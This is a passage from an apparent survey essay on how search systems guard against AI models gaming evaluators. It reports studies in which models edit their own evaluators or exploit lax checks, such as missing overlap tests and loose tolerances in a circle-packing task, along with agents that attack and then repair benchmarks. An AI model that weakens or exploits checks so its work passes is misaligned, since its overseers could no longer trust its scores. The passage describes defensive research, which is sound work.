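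Most of this evidence comes from programs that no search had selected for passing review. Vesper is the exception, but each of its runs had only a few hundred candidates, too few to show how a reviewer would perform after tens of thousands. One precaution is to have a second reviewer, either a model or a person, judge only the finalists and to keep that verdict out of the search. The search then can't adapt to it, just as it can't adapt to held-out cases.

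### Repairs written by models

Models can also repair evaluators, which is riskier than reviewing candidates because a model could raise its scores by weakening the checks. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write solutions and to edit a local evaluator, and limits this risk with a second evaluator that the model can't edit. When the two evaluators disagree about a solution, the system saves that solution as a test case. It accepts a repair only if the repaired evaluator resolves more of these disagreements and still handles the earlier cases correctly.

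Luo and colleagues' circle-packing experiment began with an evaluator that checked neither overlaps nor borders. The model soon reached a score of 35.46, while the trusted evaluator returned zero. The first repair added both checks but allowed a tolerance of 10^−8. A later candidate exploited that tolerance, and the second repair reduced it to the specified 10^−12. The search then reached 2.635983. The trusted evaluator was available from the start and checks a packing almost instantly, so the repairs weren't necessary here. The method would be more useful when the trusted check is slow or scarce, like a submission to a competition. Luo and colleagues caution that agreement on the saved cases doesn't guarantee agreement on future ones.

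Repairs can make an evaluator too strict. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one agent attacks an evaluator and another repairs it. This reduced the success rate of attacks to zero, but one repair disabled a part of Python that legitimate solutions needed. The repairing agent noticed and narrowed the defence. Attacks still failed, and 94 percent of legitimate attempts passed. Later updates from a shared pool of defences restored the broader defence. The researchers conclude that the loop needs a third agent that tries to solve the task honestly, to reveal false rejections.

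*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) adds a model that reviews each repair. This model blocks changes that weaken a check, add a check that tests nothing, or require more precision than the task specifies.

Small repairs may also be easier to get right. In a debugging task in *VeriEvolve* (2026), a model failed all four attempts to regenerate an evaluator without help. It succeeded within two or three attempts when it received one correct and one incorrect example and could make only a local change. The examples need an independent check. An external check rejected one of the 36 results that the system's own evaluators had accepted. That result would otherwise have become a false reference for later repairs.
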